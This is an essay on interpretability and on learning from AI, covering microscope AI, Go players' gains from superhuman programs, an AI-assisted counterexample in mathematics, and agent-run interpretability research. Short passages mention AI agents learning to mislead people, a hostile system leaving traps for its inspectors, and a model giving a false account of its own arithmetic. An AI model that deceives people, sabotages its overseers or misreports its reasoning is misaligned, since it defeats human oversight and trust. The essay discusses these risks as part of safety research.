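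They were weaker because the explanation wasn't exact. Each part of a network also contained small leftovers that looked like noise, and a proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way. Suppose one part passes on errors of +1 and −1, and the next part adds them. The errors cancel, but a proof based only on their size has to allow for a total error of 2. If the allowance doubles at each of ten steps, it ends up more than a thousand times too large. Topos Institute slides about the research (2024) give a real example, in which a quantity of about 1.8 came out as 97 when the proof put a limit on each piece in turn.

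In practice the leftovers can be harmless. When Gross and colleagues removed one of them, the part of the attention that depends on a number's position, average accuracy hardly changed, but they couldn't assume this in the short proofs. The networks had only one layer and no MLP neurons, so the study doesn't show how long a proof for a language model would need to be. It does suggest that unexplained leftovers could become a bigger problem with more layers.

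One way around this is to use estimates instead of proofs. A proof about 100 coin tosses has to allow for 100 heads, but an estimate can assume between 35 and 65, an assumption that fails about once in 500 times. ARC, which supported the work of Gross and colleagues, is looking for mathematical explanations that can rely on estimates like this. These explanations don't have to be in words, so a computer might check one that no person could read. That would help someone decide whether to trust a network, but it wouldn't teach them what the network has learned.

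## Why not just ask the AI, or study what it produces?

People have learned a lot from AI without looking inside it. Professional Go players improved by studying with superhuman programs, and mathematicians worked out the idea behind an AI's discovery from the formula it produced. Language models can also explain things in plain words. Reading a network's internals usually takes much more effort, so it is worth doing only if it teaches us something the easier methods don't.

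### Microscope AI

One possible advantage is safety. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, set out the argument in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah suggested that developers could train a model to predict data and never let it act. People would study what the model had learned and then decide for themselves what to do. Cammarata, then a colleague of Olah's, named this "microscope AI".

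Hubinger uses Google Translate to explain the difference. Normally a user puts in a sentence and gets back a translation. A microscope would instead give the user access to the knowledge of languages that the translations depend on.

An AI agent, which takes actions to reach a goal, may learn to mislead people if that helps it reach the goal. A question-answering model can have a similar problem if training rewards answers that please people. But a model that people only study doesn't choose its outputs for their effects on anyone. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Hubinger's post, called this the important safety feature of the proposal because it rules out manipulation.

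Somebody still has to train the model, and Byrnes wasn't sure this could be done safely. He had half-joked about training it in an underground bunker, then cutting the power and digging it up to inspect it. Even then, he wrote, a hostile system could have left traps on its hard drive for the people reading the drive.

### Would anyone wait for the microscope?

An agent can act at once, but people using a microscope must first understand what they see and decide what to do about it. A company that relied on microscopes would probably fall behind rivals that used agents. According to Hubinger, Olah mostly agreed, and expected interpretability to be more useful for catching problems in models before release. Microscopes might be enough for a while if one group of developers had a large enough lead to move slowly.

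Understanding models could also speed up AI development, leaving less time to make AI safe. Olah thought this was some way off. His team had noticed that the neurons for three-dimensional curvature in InceptionV1 all form in one place, which suggested adding more neurons there. Meanwhile, someone else added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results. But when Olah asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, almost all said they would care if it helped them improve their models. If they meant it, interpretability will attract the most support just as it starts to speed up AI development.

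Microscope AI may also suit science better than strategy, provided that the network has learned how the world works and not just a shortcut. Science seeks a world model, an account of how something works, while strategy requires a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The rules of Go fit on a page, but nobody could write down everything that goes into playing it as well as AlphaGo. People can also use part of a world model, such as a few of the reactions in a cell, without the rest, but a player who knows only part of a policy may lose every game.

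Results from Go fit this so far. In a later review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan pointed out that programs stronger than AlphaGo had been freely available for a couple of years, yet he knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from their internals. As far as he was aware, people didn't know whether the programs had learned the mathematics of the late endgame, the one part of Go that mathematicians have worked out. He couldn't tell whether this was because people hadn't tried.

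### Go after AlphaGo

Go players learned a lot from the outside. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. For each position they had KataGo, a superhuman program, choose its own move and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two moves. They then scored the player's move as

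$$100\% - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the player's move})$$

If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the score is 97%.

Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared in 2017. A separate study by Choi and colleagues, summarised in *Computers and chess masters*, put the gain at about two percentage points in less than two years. It also found that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

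Players also began to experiment earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence of moves not found in any earlier game in their records. Before 2016 these novel moves were worse on average than ordinary moves, but afterwards the gap almost closed. The table shows the average quality of each kind of move in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves before superhuman AI and adjusted for the player and the stage of the game.

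| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

The players may simply have copied the programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that people have chosen the same moves as such programs much more often since 2017, and suggests copying as a possible reason. But when Shin and colleagues left out the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest showed a similar improvement. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, and players could hardly have memorised those, because 99% of games no longer follow any recorded sequence by move 21.

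These tests make pure memorisation unlikely. But KataGo also scores the players, so one who has picked up its general style may score better for that reason alone. This probably doesn't matter much, since KataGo is far stronger than any person and its style wins games.

A natural experiment makes it less likely that some other change in professional Go around 2017 explains the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes another study by Shin and colleagues, which looked at Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs. These players did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

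*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that players benefit from observing the AI's reasoning processes. Players can see this reasoning in what Go programs display, which is the estimated chance of winning after each candidate move and the moves predicted to follow. A player can try a different move and see how the program would exploit it, as many times as necessary. This is much more informative than a record of AlphaGo's games, and it doesn't require interpreting the program's neurons.

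Human players are still much weaker than AI. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no person has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one in 1,600 games against it. Much of the gap comes from the program's search, which people can't imitate. DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero's network was rated only 3,055 without search.

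### Digesting a counterexample

Mathematicians have had a similar experience with a single formula. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The conjecture was that if such a map is reversible near every point, meaning that different inputs close to that point give different outputs, then it must be reversible as a whole.

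On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three numbers. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer:

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

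This map sends $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ all to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so the input can't be recovered from the output. Anyone can check this by hand, and a short calculation shows that the map is locally reversible. But the calculation doesn't explain why such a formula should exist. About 1,300 terms have to cancel, but each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

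The next day Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog. Building on geometric explanations that others had already found, he traced the formula to something simple, the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Consider the product

$$(t-1)(t-2)(t-5)$$

Someone who sees only the product can't tell whether the linear factor was $t-1$, $t-2$ or $t-5$, so multiplication isn't reversible overall. But someone who knows that it was $t-1$ can still recognise it after a tiny change to the product, because one root will still be near 1 and the others will not. Multiplication is therefore reversible close up, as the counterexample requires. (Doubling one factor and halving the other also leaves the product unchanged, so Tao adds a condition that fixes their scale.)

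The last step is to turn this into a map on ordinary three-dimensional space. The pairs of factors form a curved space with too many dimensions, so Tao takes a three-dimensional slice of it. There are three kinds of slice, and only one can be straightened out into ordinary space. Tao verifies this with algebra but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation". *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes another approach and explains which combinations of $x$, $y$ and $z$ appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them.

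So mathematicians got most of the idea from the answer alone. It helped that the answer was short and easy to check. They also did not need to know how Fable had found it, because Tao's explanation is about the formula and would be just as good wherever the formula came from. A prediction about a disease is different, because checking it may require a long experiment.

Even in mathematics, this kind of study takes time. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 research papers at once. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) found "some tremendous ideas" in them but called the papers atrociously written and noted that some were wrong. If AI can produce results faster than people can digest them, many of the ideas may go unread.

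### Asking the model

Asking the model to explain its own results would be quicker, but its explanation can be fluent and false. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it said that it had carried the 1. That is a good way to teach addition, but the model's internals showed that it had used a different method.

Whether such a mistake matters depends on what the reader wants to learn. If a model explains a proof, the reader can check the steps and ignore how the model found them. But suppose a model calls a mole cancerous and gives its ragged edge as the reason. The edge may have had nothing to do with the model's answer, or, like the fishermen's fingers, it may be a useful clue only in the training photographs. A doctor can test whether the explanation helps with new patients, but it could pass that test and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

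There may also be no words for what the model has learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new ones. It argues that even if existing words could describe any concept at length, such descriptions would be too clumsy. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time, and they couldn't make words like "houseboat".

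A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word and train only its list, without changing the rest of the model. People can put one such word in a prompt to control the length of the model's answers, and another to control their variety. A third word stands for the model's own standard of a good response. People can learn what that standard is by using the word in prompts and reading the results.

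New words may also make researchers less likely to see human concepts in a network that doesn't have them. OpenAI researchers once found a "sentiment neuron", a name that suggests the network has the human concept of sentiment. A new name would have made readers more likely to ask how the network's concept differs from the human one. A useful word must also be neither too narrow nor too broad. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs at one table is too narrow for most people to need, and "thing" is too broad to convey much.

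This is a promising way to refer to machine concepts, but Hewitt and colleagues admit that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it. Their trials tested length, variety and quality, which people already roughly understand. The trials show more clearly that a model can learn a new word from people than that people can learn a new idea from a model. The method also works only with models that read prompts.

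### Models built to be readable

Another option is to build a model that people can understand without much reverse engineering. A concept bottleneck model has to describe an image using a list of concepts and base its answer only on that list. MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) gives the example of a model that detects "yellow legs" and "blue wings" before it identifies a bird as a barn swallow.

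Experts usually choose the concepts in advance, so they can't learn a new one from this kind of model. The concept scores can also carry unrelated information, which researchers call leakage. For example, a model that scores "yellow legs" from 0 to 1 could learn to give 0.91 to one species and 0.92 to another, even if their legs are equally yellow.

The MIT team took its concepts from an image classifier, using a sparse autoencoder to extract features the classifier had already learned. A language model described each feature in words, and the team then restricted the classifier to at most five of these features for each answer. The result was more accurate than other concept bottlenecks on tasks such as identifying birds and skin lesions, but less accurate than ordinary models. The descriptions are also a limitation, because a feature that matches no human concept will get a misleading or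 vague name.

Developers can also force most of a network's weights to be zero during training. A neuron with 1,000 inputs but only four non-zero weights has a formula that fits on one line. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models this way and could explain simple tasks with much smaller circuits than in ordinary models. However, the models needed far more computing power than ordinary ones to perform as well.

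Posner and colleagues, who object that interpretability explains the model and not the world, make a more ambitious proposal. Their "mechanistic world models" would have a shared library of mechanisms, each consisting of a calculation and a list of the kinds of quantity it applies to. For instance, a model could apply a gravity mechanism, which takes two masses and a distance, to the sun and the Earth, then reuse it for the Earth and the moon. Training would favour a small library that explains many systems, and the model would suggest experiments to decide between rival explanations.

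So far this is only a proposal. Posner and colleagues also want the model to learn the kinds of quantity on its own, without labels. People would then have to work out that one of them is mass, or that another is something physicists have never measured. That would still be interpretability work, though it should be easier than searching an ordinary network.

### Letting AI do the reading

AI could also take over the slow work of interpretability. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes explanations of how a model works, tests them with experiments, checks the results and revises the explanations. The agents can use 32 standard methods and a map of 13,000 earlier studies.

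To measure Mechanist's reliability, Wang and colleagues gave it the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers themselves, and had it design experiments to test them. Human experts gave its work average scores between 83% and 92% in four areas, such as experimental design and data use. These scores were roughly 9 to 13 points higher than those of Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. But because Mechanist was told each claim, the test measures how well it can confirm a result, which is easier than finding one.

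It has also produced findings of its own. In a small language model, it identified an attention head that helps the model track what someone else believes. When it removed this head, the model's accuracy on questions about other people's beliefs fell from 86% to 34%.

A test with Evo 2, the DNA model, is closer to learning about nature. Evo 2 doesn't take written instructions, so researchers who want DNA with a particular property usually generate many sequences and pick the best. Mechanist searched existing descriptions of Evo 2's features for one associated with the alpha helix, a coil found in many proteins, and strengthened that feature while Evo 2 generated DNA. Across 900 sequences, the predicted share of the protein in such coils rose from 43.8% to 56.6%. When a random feature was strengthened instead, the share was 43.2%.

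No laboratory made these proteins, and biologists have known about the alpha helix for decades. Mechanist found the right feature because somebody had already described it in familiar terms. Mechanist could still save a lot of work, though Wang and colleagues recommend that people continue to set the goals and the standards of evidence.

### Do people still learn if machines do both?

If one AI makes a discovery and another explains it, people may end up with a correct explanation that nobody has absorbed. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners raised a similar worry in a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They object to AI companies using open problems as a benchmark. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* reports that they regard "conceptual understanding and insight" as the real goal. In the past, solving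 a famous problem usually required a new idea, so the solution was a good sign that somebody had understood something. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the declaration, adds that mathematicians then spend years discussing and simplifying such ideas until students can learn them.

Some of the learning also happens before anyone has an answer. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He wrote out the cubes and took the differences between them, then the differences between those:

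$$0,\,1,\,8,\,27,\,64 \;\to\; 1,\,7,\,19,\,37 \;\to\; 6,\,12,\,18 \;\to\; 6,\,6$$

He noticed that for $n$th powers this always ends in a constant, $n!$ (here 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He didn't prove the theorem, but he learned a lot from trying, more than he would have if an AI had given him the proof. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, warns in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians risk losing this direct experience of understanding.

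Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind is less worried. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He thinks AI will force people to choose what is worth understanding, and that understanding is partly a luxury. This seems right for someone who only needs to know that a result is true. But to see where else an idea might apply, someone has to understand it well, unless machines do that too.

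The Go players learned partly because they have to choose their own moves in tournaments, even though they can study with a program at home. Scientists have no such rule, and a biologist who can get a good prediction from a model in seconds has little reason to spend months finding out how the model works. Levent Doğan, in the same post as Nguyen, notes that universities have long rewarded researchers for the number of results they publish. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" comparable to the credit for new proofs. Without an incentive like this, better explanations from AI may not lead to much more human understanding.

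### Models that can't explain themselves

Studying a model's internals is most likely to be worth the effort when the model has no language and its answers are hard to check, as with a DNA model. Researchers can learn something from its outputs by changing one letter of DNA at a time and watching the prediction. A stretch of 1,000 letters allows only 3,000 such changes. But if an effect depends on two letters together, there are about 4.5 million pairs of changes to try, and for three letters there are billions of combinations. A feature inside the model that responds to the combination could show researchers where to look.

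Chess is a less clear case. A chess program can't explain what two of its moves have in common, and *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* used concept vectors to select the groups of puzzles that grandmasters studied. But Go players improved without any such help, and players can soon find out whether an idea works by trying it in a game.

A language model could write an explanation of a DNA model's predictions. But if it had only the predictions to work from, it would have the same millions of combinations to consider as a person would. It would also need access to the DNA model's internals, as Mechanist had with Evo 2.
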